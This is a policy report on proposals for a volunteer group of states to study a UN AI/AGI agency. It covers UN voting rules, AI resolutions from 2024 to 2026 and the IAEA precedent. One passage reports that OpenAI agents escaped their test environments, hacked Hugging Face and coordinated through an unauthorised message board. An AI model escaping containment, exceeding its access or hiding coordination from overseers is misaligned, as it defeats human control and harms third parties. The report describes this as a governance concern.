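# A Committee of the Willing for a UN AI or AGI Agency: How Groups of States Study and Build Institutions Without Full UN Consensus

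## The proposal and the UN rules it depends on

A Committee of the Willing would be a volunteer group of states that studies whether the United Nations (UN) should have an agency for artificial intelligence (AI) or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects and there is no vote. Advocates of the committee want the study to start before such a consensus exists. The name echoes "coalition of the willing", the label the United States gave to the states that backed its 2003 invasion of Iraq, and has some of the same negative associations.

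The proposal consists of only one line on a slide and an earlier open letter that made a rather different request. Its chances depend mostly on the committee's legal form and on a few articles in the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty.

### From a drafting committee to a study committee

The main advocate is Jerome Glenn, chief executive of the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation in Washington. In May 2026 he prepared a briefing, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. It ends with a slide of six items "For Discussion". One is a draft UN resolution that would set up a "Committee of the Willing" to carry out a feasibility study on a UN "AI/AGI Agency". A feasibility study here means examining whether an agency could work, what it would do, what it would cost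 and how states could found it. The slide has nothing on which states would join, who would pay or how long the work would take.

Another slide suggests why a separate study might appeal to Glenn. It quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, as regretting that the panel has no working group on AGI and that its members worry much more about present harms. If the panel will not take up AGI, people who want AGI studied need to do the work elsewhere.

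The older version of the committee had a different job, which was to draft a UN convention on AI. On 9 September 2024 the Millennium Project, the World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation sent an open letter to Philémon Yang, then the incoming president of the Assembly. According to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), 230 people from politics, business and research signed it. They asked for a special session of the Assembly on AGI, and for a resolution there to create the committee of the willing. One section of the convention would cover narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks) and another would cover AGI. The signatories thought the convention might lead in time to a specialized agency, an organisation with its own treaty and members that is linked to the UN by an agreement.

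In 2024 the committee was to write a treaty, but in 2026 it was to write a study. The new task is much less ambitious but probably sensible, because a state can join a study and still conclude that the agency is a bad idea, whereas joining a drafting committee more or less means accepting that there should be a treaty. The agency, a possible by-product of the convention in 2024, became the whole subject of the study in 2026. Glenn's slides contain no explanation of these changes.

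The announcement of the letter gives the number of signatories but not their names, and no full list has surfaced. One signatory, the Chinese conservationist Zhou Jinfeng, made his signature public. CBCGDF's *ZHOU Jinfeng Signed the Open Letter on the Development, Security and Governance* (2024), a notice from the foundation he leads, shows that the organisers were collecting names by 23 July 2024 and hoped for a resolution that September. According to the notice, the signatories also wanted strong support for a "universal consensus" on how to govern AI, which fits poorly with a committee of volunteers. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Angelica (2024), in *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, largely followed the announcement, and she disclosed that she advises the Millennium Project.

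Glenn had asked the UN for a feasibility study before. In The Millennium Project's *Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2021), he and 201 other signatories proposed a UN Office on Strategic Threats, which would track long-term dangers to human survival, including advanced AI. They wanted a General Assembly resolution giving the UN secretariat the mandate to study the office's feasibility. Under the new proposal, willing states would carry out the study instead of UN staff.

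There is no publicly known draft of the 2026 resolution, or any state known to have offered to sponsor it, though either may exist. Only governments can submit a resolution to the Assembly, so until one does, the Committee of the Willing remains a private organisation's suggestion.

### The Council of Presidents and its report on AGI

Much of the proposal's apparent authority comes from the Council of Presidents, whose members are former presidents of the UN General Assembly, a post usually held for one year. Scoop's *Past General Assembly Presidents Voice Concern At Threat Of UN's Marginalization* dates the council's founding to November 1997, while the futurist David Wood gives 1992 in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on his blog dw2 (2025). The council's members offer advice, but they have no votes in the Assembly and cannot commit the UN to anything.

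In a 2009 memorandum circulated by the United Nations, the Council described plans to serve as an advisory body to the sitting Assembly president. Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine sponsored a draft resolution to give the Council observer status, which would have let it attend Assembly meetings in its own right. Delegates questioned whether a non-governmental body could qualify, and the sponsors withdrew the draft in December, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* record.

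At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council called for a panel of experts on AGI, which Glenn formed and chaired. The other members were Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Lan Xue from China, Jaan Tallinn from Estonia, Renan Araujo from Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak from South Korea, Mariana Todorova from Bulgaria and José Jaime Villalobos from Costa Rica. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, all of them served in their personal capacities, so they did not represent their governments. The panel delivered its report in April 2025 at a meeting in Bratislava, which 14 former presidents attended, and the Council published it in May.

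The panel argued that companies are spending enormous sums competing to reach AGI first, which pulls their effort away from safety. All its members thought AGI might well arrive within the decade. Because national and international rules take years to build, the panel said governments have to start now. It listed six outcomes to avoid: irreversible loss of human oversight, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, concentration of power, existential risk, and the loss of benefits that well-managed AGI could bring. It wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI to consider four measures. The details below follow the report's Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), and the English extracts on Wood's blog.

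1. A global AGI observatory would track research and give member states early warnings.
2. An international system of best practices and certification would cover secure and trustworthy AGI. The published text under this heading merely repeats a general sentence about the need for governance. Glenn's slides supply the substance, which is to check that systems stay under control, do not deceive and conform to human values.
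3. A UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details to later protocols, would define tiers of risk. Lower tiers would call for standards and licences, higher ones for joint research facilities, and the treaty would also set red lines for development.
4. A feasibility study would examine a UN agency for AGI, "ideally in an expedited process". The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspection body, as a model that others had suggested, and added that AGI is far harder to govern than nuclear energy.

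The panel gave no reasoning on who should carry out the study, and the body of its report contains no committee of the willing. On the wider process, the panel thought it especially important that all nations be represented, and thought only the UN seemed well placed to achieve this. A volunteer committee could serve the fourth recommendation's wish for speed, but would make the process less universal. Glenn's later materials do not resolve that tension. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, repeated the four recommendations that November and hoped for the whole programme within three years, but did not include the committee. The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* backed the report and a special session. The press release *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, also from the Club of Rome, dates the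 letter to 16 March 2026. Glenn signed the letter, which also left out the committee.

Several news outlets wrongly presented the report as a statement by the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* said the United Nations had issued a warning, and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* said much the same. The mistake is understandable because the Council has "United Nations" in its name, and The Millennium Project's announcement, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), stressed that the panel had formally submitted the report to the Assembly president. Submission only means that the president's office received it. Glenn also gained access to UN circles. The Millennium Project (2025) reported that in September 2025 he addressed the Council in New York and joined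 a dinner with the new Assembly president, Annalena Baerbock. Neither the submission nor these meetings amount to a decision by member states.

Glenn runs the organisation that sent the 2024 letter, and he chaired the Council's panel, signed the Club of Rome letter and wrote the 2026 slides. These four documents come from one campaign, so they are not four independent endorsements of the committee. The panel's report still deserves a serious reading, because the panel included some of the best-known researchers in the field.

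### What the agency would be about

The definition of AGI is less settled than these documents imply. The panel's report uses two. Its summary defines AGI as systems that match or surpass human intelligence in "diverse" cognitive tasks, while its introduction says "most" cognitive tasks. The panel's terms of reference contain a third, under which AGI can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on many new problems. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a research organisation that tests AI models, collects others. A 1997 definition depended on whether a system could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

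These differences would determine what a feasibility study covers. In his 2026 slides Glenn divides AGI into early, middle and late stages and notes that, on the "diverse tasks" definition of the early stage, some people think AGI already exists. An agency for that stage would have to deal with products that companies already sell. His middle stage consists of systems that rewrite their own code and improve themselves, and an agency for those would mostly be preparing for systems he expects in two to five years. The last slide uses the phrase "AI/AGI Agency", which leaves the choice open. States that disagree about AGI might find that convenient at the start, but the committee would have to choose between two agencies of very different size before it could estimate a budget.

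### Three ways to constitute the committee

The word "willing" leaves open where the committee gets its authority. The three plausible sources differ greatly in what they require from states outside the group.

Glenn has asked for a **UN-mandated committee**. The General Assembly would create it by resolution, give it a task and a deadline, and receive its report. Members would volunteer, but a majority of voting states would first have to agree to create the committee. It would have a recognised place in the UN and could more easily draw on UN staff, some of whom had already surveyed the organisation's institutional models for AI in a United Nations (2024) white paper. The mandate would also bring legitimacy. In her foreword to a handbook on the Assembly by the Swiss Mission to the UN, Doris Leuthard, then president of Switzerland, attributed the Assembly's legitimacy to its universal membership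 and the rule of one country, one vote. The committee would gain some of that legitimacy even if only twenty states did the work.

A **self-convened group** needs no resolution. Some governments agree to meet, share the costs and write the study, and any one of them can then ask the Secretary-General to circulate it as a UN document. Slovakia did this in April 2025 for UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025), which reached all members as an annex to a letter from the Slovak mission. Circulation gives delegates the text but does not imply approval. If the group wants the Assembly to endorse its findings, it still has to win a vote, but by then it has a finished study to show.

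The last possibility is a **group that founds its own organisation**. The willing states go beyond the study, negotiate a treaty and open an agency for those that ratify it. They can then offer the UN a relationship agreement, a contract that links the agency to the UN and typically covers reporting, information sharing and attendance at each other's meetings. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, which is the obvious weakness for AI, because a state that stays outside can keep building the systems that worry the others.

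A group could move through these forms in turn, and might well begin on its own authority and seek a mandate later. The form it starts with determines whom it has to persuade. As advocates say, all three forms offer a way around the lack of consensus, but the one Glenn proposed would still need permission.

### Consensus and votes in the Assembly

If a government does table a resolution for a UN-mandated committee, its sponsors would first try for consensus, which in practice means negotiating the text in informal meetings until no objections remain. The last step is often a silence procedure, in which the diplomats in charge circulate a final draft with a deadline and treat it as agreed if no delegation objects in time. In the United Nations' *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025), for example, the two diplomats who led talks on one resolution asked for last comments on a revised draft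 and said they planned to begin a silence procedure soon afterwards.

One state can block consensus by breaking the silence or by asking for a vote when the text reaches the Assembly. The Charter, however, does not require consensus for any Assembly decision. Consensus is a habit that delegations value because a text everyone supports carries more weight. Sponsors who want to keep it will often weaken their draft to satisfy a single objector. This gives the objector influence, but only as long as the sponsors prefer a weaker text to a vote.

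Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, each member of the General Assembly has one vote, and the Assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority of members "present and voting". The Assembly's rules of procedure don't count an abstention as voting, so abstentions lower the number of yes votes needed. A resolution would need 97 votes if all 193 members voted yes or no, but it usually needs far fewer. In its seventy-ninth session, the United Nations reported, the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States by 114 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 19 members abstaining. In that vote, 58 yes votes would have been enough. The five permanent members of the Security Council can use their veto only in the Council, not in the Assembly. In February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote on the 40 experts for the UN's scientific panel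 on AI, and the Assembly reportedly appointed them anyway.

The objection was that the panel's mandate went too far, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

Article 18 requires two-thirds of the votes cast for Assembly decisions on "important questions", including recommendations on international peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. A committee to study an AI agency is not on the list, so a simple majority should suffice. But the Council's panel described AGI as a possible source of weapons of mass destruction, and if sponsors built a resolution on that language, they would give opponents grounds to argue that it concerns peace and security. Opponents could also ask the Assembly to declare the matter important, which takes only a simple majority. With 115 votes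 cast, the threshold would then rise from 58 to 77, but one state still could not block the resolution alone.

The special session that the 2024 letter asked for is harder to obtain than the committee itself. Under Article 20, the Secretary-General convenes one at the request of the Security Council or of a majority of all members (97 states), so under the majority route a state that does nothing in effect counts against the request. The sponsors do not need a special session, because they could introduce the same resolution in a regular session, which opens every September.

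The Assembly can create the committee by resolution under Article 22, which allows it to establish whatever subsidiary organs it thinks necessary for its work. A subsidiary organ has no treaty of its own. The Assembly sets its task and can change or abolish it by another resolution. The Assembly can invite states to take part, but it cannot compel them to do so or make a government or an AI company hand over information.

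Funding is the weaker point. If the committee draws on the UN budget, the Assembly's budget committee has to consider the cost. Its members have tried since the 1980s to reach the broadest possible agreement, so a large contributor that holds out can have more influence than its single vote would suggest. Voluntary contributions from the willing states would avoid most of this problem.

### From a study to an agency

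If the study favours a UN agency, the legal route depends on which kind the states choose, because "UN agency" is a loose term. The quickest option would be another subsidiary organ under Article 22, which needs only a resolution and a budget. It would have few powers over states, for the reasons just given.

A specialized agency takes longer to set up than a body created by a General Assembly resolution. Under Article 59 the UN can start negotiations among the states concerned, but governments must create the agency by treaty. Each government decides whether to sign and ratify, and the treaty takes effect once it has the number of ratifications specified in its text. Article 57 reserves the name "specialized agency" for organisations with wide international responsibilities in economic, social, health and related fields. Finally, under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN body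 of 54 elected states, negotiates a relationship agreement with the new organisation, and the General Assembly approves it. The UN Industrial Development Organization went through both processes. The Assembly created it by resolution in 1966. States adopted a treaty to turn it into a specialized agency in 1979, and ratification took until 1985.

The IAEA, the model that advocates of an AGI agency mention most, is not formally a specialized agency. It has its own treaty and a relationship agreement with the UN, but it reports mainly to the General Assembly. Its statute, as reproduced in IAEA (2026), requires it to report annually to the Assembly and, where appropriate, to the Security Council, and to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. An AI agency with security tasks might fit this arrangement better than Article 57, which covers economic and social fields.

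No single state can stop the others from founding an agency by any of these routes unless the founders give it that power, for instance by making its ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect. The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty did this with 44 named states, and the treaty is still not in force. The founders of an AI agency would be tempted to do the same with the United States and China, because an agency without them would have no authority over the companies that build most of the leading models.

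## How far UN members have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

An AI agency would need the United States and China, but by September 2026 they openly disagreed over whether the UN should have any part in governing AI. Two years earlier, the General Assembly had adopted an AI resolution led by each country, both without a vote. In 2025 members also agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The United States then turned against both, and in November 2026 its European allies, for their own reasons, opposed a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue.

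### Two resolutions without a vote

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also help sustainable development, with respect for human rights from design to use. China was one of the co-sponsors, and the Morning Star put their number at 123.

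China led the next resolution, in July, on the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, without a vote. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), an article in a Russian business daily, reports 140 supporters, which must be the number of states that co-sponsored the text.

Governments could accept both texts easily because neither created a new body or gave the UN authority over any company. The American resolution also left open the hardest question, how to govern AI systems. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported that members described such governance in the resolution as "an evolving area" that needed more discussion. The consensus of 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would have responded to a proposed agency.

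Military AI was still contentious. Later in 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted no, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft committed states to very little, as it only encouraged voluntary cooperation and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report.

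The United States voted for that resolution in 2024. In 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Because the resolutions were similar, the change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably explains more of the switch than differences in wording do.

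### The advisory body and the question of an agency

The UN had already taken advice on whether to create an AI agency. In 2023 it formed a 39-member advisory body on the international governance of AI, and in September 2024 the body published a report with seven recommendations (CNews, *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США*, 2026). The report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

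The advisers discussed an agency but put it off, leaving it out of their seven recommendations. They thought member states might have to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, they preferred the small office, which could coordinate work UN bodies were already doing.

Advocates of a Committee of the Willing can fairly cite this passage, because the advisers postponed an agency rather than rejecting it. But the advisers' condition is vague. "More serious" could mean a single bad incident or years of accumulating evidence, so governments that do not want an agency can always say the time has not come. A feasibility study could help by proposing a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability at which states would have to reconsider an agency. The study would also need to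 show why the lighter bodies the advisers recommended are not enough, and members have only recently set up the first two.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again by consensus. The panel has 40 experts who assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI. The Dialogue is a forum for discussing policy and building consensus. Its wider aims are to support the UN's development goals and narrow digital divides.

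According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. It warned other members not to take this as a retreat from the group's priorities of help with building national capacity and a real part in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States asked for a vote on another resolution at the same meeting, but not on the AI text.

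The panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research and to issue an annual report. This mandate gives it no power to inspect companies or enforce rules. Its members serve in their personal capacities, so their findings do not commit their home governments. Two members are American and two are Chinese, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

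In a remark quoted in Glenn's slides, Yoshua Bengio regretted that the panel has no working group on AGI. The panel did touch on the subject in September 2026, when it published an account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. This kind of loss of control is what most worries the people who want an AGI agency.

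So the difference in task is a better argument for a separate committee than the lack of a working group. The panel's forty experts can review the evidence on loss of control, but their mandate does not cover what an agency would cost, which powers states would give it or what form its treaty would take. Diplomats, lawyers and budget officials have to work those out.

### The vote on the panel's members

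The consensus on the panel lasted less than six months. The United States forced a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection went far beyond the choice of experts, and it would apply even more strongly to an AI agency.

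Very few governments shared the American argument. The European Union welcomed the appointments in a joint statement with 15 other states, including close American partners such as Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest.

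The United Kingdom supported the panel and asked its experts to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The British representative linked this to legitimacy, arguing that governments will only use reports they trust. A future study committee would do well to adopt and publish similar procedures.

The February vote is the most encouraging recent one for supporters of the Committee of the Willing. The United States opposed a UN body on AI as strongly as it could, and only one other country voted with it. But 72 of the 193 members do not appear in the count, and the vote concerned appointments to an existing body, which are easier to support than a new committee whose report might lead to a treaty.

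### Geneva and the volunteer groups of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva over two days in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. Its co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They argued that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and that the UN offers a distinctive place to work on the problem.

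A summary by two co-chairs is a modest result because other governments don't have to accept its conclusions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the difficulty of going further to the participation of all countries on formally equal terms. This gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, but makes it hard for governments to agree on more than the minimum that all of them can accept. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder job because its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on which areas of AI governance should come first.

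That leaves room for a smaller group of volunteers to prepare a study between sessions and bring it to the Dialogue, where every member could comment on it. The Dialogue could not approve an agency, but the comments could show early which parts of the idea governments support and which they will not accept.

Volunteers were already forming groups on AI within the UN. Two of them date from July 2026: the AI for Good Global Commission, which shares its name with the AI for Good summits of the UN's telecommunications agency, and a coalition on children's rights. Protecting children from AI-related harms stands out among the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and few governments would want to argue against it in public. Both groups are evidence that work on AI at the UN can start with those who want to do it. They are much weaker evidence that states would volunteer to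 study an agency, which is a more divisive subject.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation, citing UN figures, reported that 128 of 194 speeches at the opening of the General Assembly's 2026 session mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Some of the activity took place outside the UN's universal bodies, including an appeal by a group of states on 21 September and a dialogue between the United States and China. The clearest statement of the disagreement came in the Security Council on 23 September.

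France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject was a matter of peace and security, and so within the Council's responsibility, because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" and that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes his speech: "A prosperous future will not be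 secured by a global regulator."

Kratsios still supported international dialogue on new technologies and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). American officials could therefore exchange technical information with a study group without contradicting him. They seem much less likely to join a group set up to examine a UN agency, because such an agency is very close to what he ruled out.

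China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position on governance. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and accused "certain major Powers" of trying to "maintain their technological edge through monopoly". He wanted states to build a global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards, better laws and emergency measures. CNews, citing Politico, reports that he wanted this system to be based on consensus.

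China sounds like a natural supporter of a UN agency, but a Committee of the Willing would start before there is consensus, which does not obviously meet Fu's last condition. He also attacked "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique in the tech sector", apparently meaning American efforts to steer countries away from Chinese technology. Chinese diplomats could easily use the same phrase about a committee made up mostly of Western volunteers.

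Russia's position was closer to China's on procedure and to America's on substance. Its representative said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Britain and France were more open to international rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write them within the UN framework. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Neither statement is an endorsement of an agency, but these two governments would be more plausible members of a study group than the Council's other three permanent members.

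The invited experts made more specific requests. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what the most capable models can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluation and verification. An agency could do all of this work, but states could also arrange much of it without one, so a fair feasibility study would have to compare the two options.

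### The Russian draft of November 2026

Two months later, members voted on a resolution to give the panel and the Dialogue further support. Russia had submitted it to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives the title, in translation, as "Supporting the functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance".

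The 13-point draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI and called for protecting human rights at every stage of an AI system's use. It also opposed letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and called for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but other accounts of the draft are similar.

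On 24 November the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. EconoTimes may have confused the vote with one on a trade resolution approved at the same time, for which it also gives 47 abstentions. But 47 is somewhat more likely, because it would bring the total taking part to 183, close to the totals for the trade vote (184) and a vote on sandstorms (183).

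The outcome is the same with either figure because abstentions do not count as votes cast. The sponsors won 79 of 136 votes, or 58 per cent, which is enough for a simple majority. A two-thirds majority of those votes would have taken 91. To reach two-thirds, the sponsors would have had to win over 12 opponents or persuade 35 abstaining states to vote yes. The draft then had to go to the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December.

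The European Union voted against the draft although it had welcomed both the panel and the Dialogue. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and that its sponsors were trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The British representative said the vote showed there was no consensus on the text. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

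Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed these objections as pretexts for delay. He said Western resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development aid. He may be partly right, since governments with leading AI companies have reasons to dislike language about monopolies. But countries outside the West shared the procedural concern. Mexico voted for the draft but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

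A resolution for a Committee of the Willing could face all of these objections. Governments that support the panel and the Dialogue might see a new committee as competition for both, and poorer states would ask who pays for their seats. The same vote of 79 to 57 would pass the resolution as an ordinary question but not as an "important question", which needs a two-thirds majority. Sponsors would therefore want to leave out any mention of weapons and international security, even though this is the strongest part of the case for an agency.

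A narrow win would also leave the committee short of members. The United States, Japan, Canada and the EU were all on the losing side in November, and a study of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would badly need their technical expertise. The choice of sponsors probably matters a great deal. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, and Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first Dialogue. A similar pair, one European and one from the developing world, would have a much better chance than Russia did of bringing both groups into the study.

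## The International Atomic Energy Agency: a statute drafted by a small group, 1953 to 1957

In 1955 eight states drafted a statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency that advocates of an AI body most often name as their model. They did this without the Soviet Union and without a UN mandate. Fourteen months after they circulated the draft, a conference of 82 states adopted a text with much the same structure.

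This makes the IAEA an attractive precedent for a Committee of the Willing, but the eight had advantages that few volunteers on AI would have. They included the United States, which sponsored the project, and all the main uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc. They also put off the hardest part, which was inspections. A state could join the agency without accepting any, and widespread inspections came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

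### Eisenhower's bank and the failed talks with Moscow

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers create an agency and give it some of their uranium and fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). The agency would store the material and distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the aim was to reduce American and Soviet stocks below the level at which either side could launch a knock-out blow. Fischer took part in the negotiations and then worked for the agency until 1981, so he knew the events well but was hardly neutral.

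The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because of the Cold War, and Eisenhower wanted to avoid a repeat. He thought states could start a bank of fissile material on a small scale without negotiating a plan for worldwide inspection, which would cause suspicion. His proposal led to the IAEA, which is now the world's best-known inspection agency.

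The United States first tried to agree on the plan with the Soviet Union alone. The U.S. State Department's confidential *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) describes months of diplomatic notes that produced no agreement. Moscow wanted the talks to alternate between the agency and a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. In April 1954 it demanded that governments accept the ban first. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that nuclear power stations produce material for bombs, so spreading them would increase the supply of that material.

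Molotov was right about the physics. Gerard Smith, an American official whom Fischer quotes, recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov had the better technical information. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop bomb material from spreading, Smith wrote, the best answer was that "ways could be found".

On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead with the plan alongside other interested states. The United States took the plan to the General Assembly that autumn, and on 4 December the Assembly endorsed it unanimously, with the Soviet Union voting in favour. In its resolution, the Assembly noted the work of the states already negotiating and hoped that the agency would be established soon. But it did not create the group, choose its members or set its task. In the terms used for the Committee of the Willing,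 the group was self-convened, won the UN's endorsement early and kept control of its own work.

### Eight states with uranium or reactors

The United States chose its partners for what they could supply. It began with Britain and Canada, its closest partners in atomic matters, and then brought in France and the two main uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. Australia and Portugal joined last, and the U.S. State Department noted that the group then included every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced substantial amounts of uranium.

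American officials knew that the group's membership looked bad at the UN. It had no Latin American member, and its only members from Asia, Africa and the Pacific were Australia and South Africa. They considered inviting Brazil and India and recognised that a wider group would win more support, but decided against it, partly because they thought eight countries were already rather a lot for drafting. The United States, Britain and Canada did most of the writing, starting from a British text, and showed the result to the other five in March 1955.

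The drafters gave the agency two purposes, promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy and ensuring that its help did not serve military ends. The proposed bank of nuclear material had lost much of its point without the Soviet Union, so they also allowed for a clearing house to match states that needed material with states willing to supply it. Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator, wanted a broad framework and left details such as the location of the headquarters for the agency to settle, which probably saved a good deal of time.

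The eight states drafting the statute spent most of their effort on the board of governors, which would run the agency. All eight agreed that the board should have more power than the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, because a few states would supply nearly everything the agency had to offer. They considered giving states votes in proportion to their contributions but dropped the idea when experts advised that contributions were too hard to value. They also considered permanent seats for named countries but gave up on this when all eight asked for one. The August 1955 draft gave the board sixteen seats. The five leading contributors of fissile material and technical help would hold five, eight uranium producers would share another five, and the General Conference would elect the remaining six.

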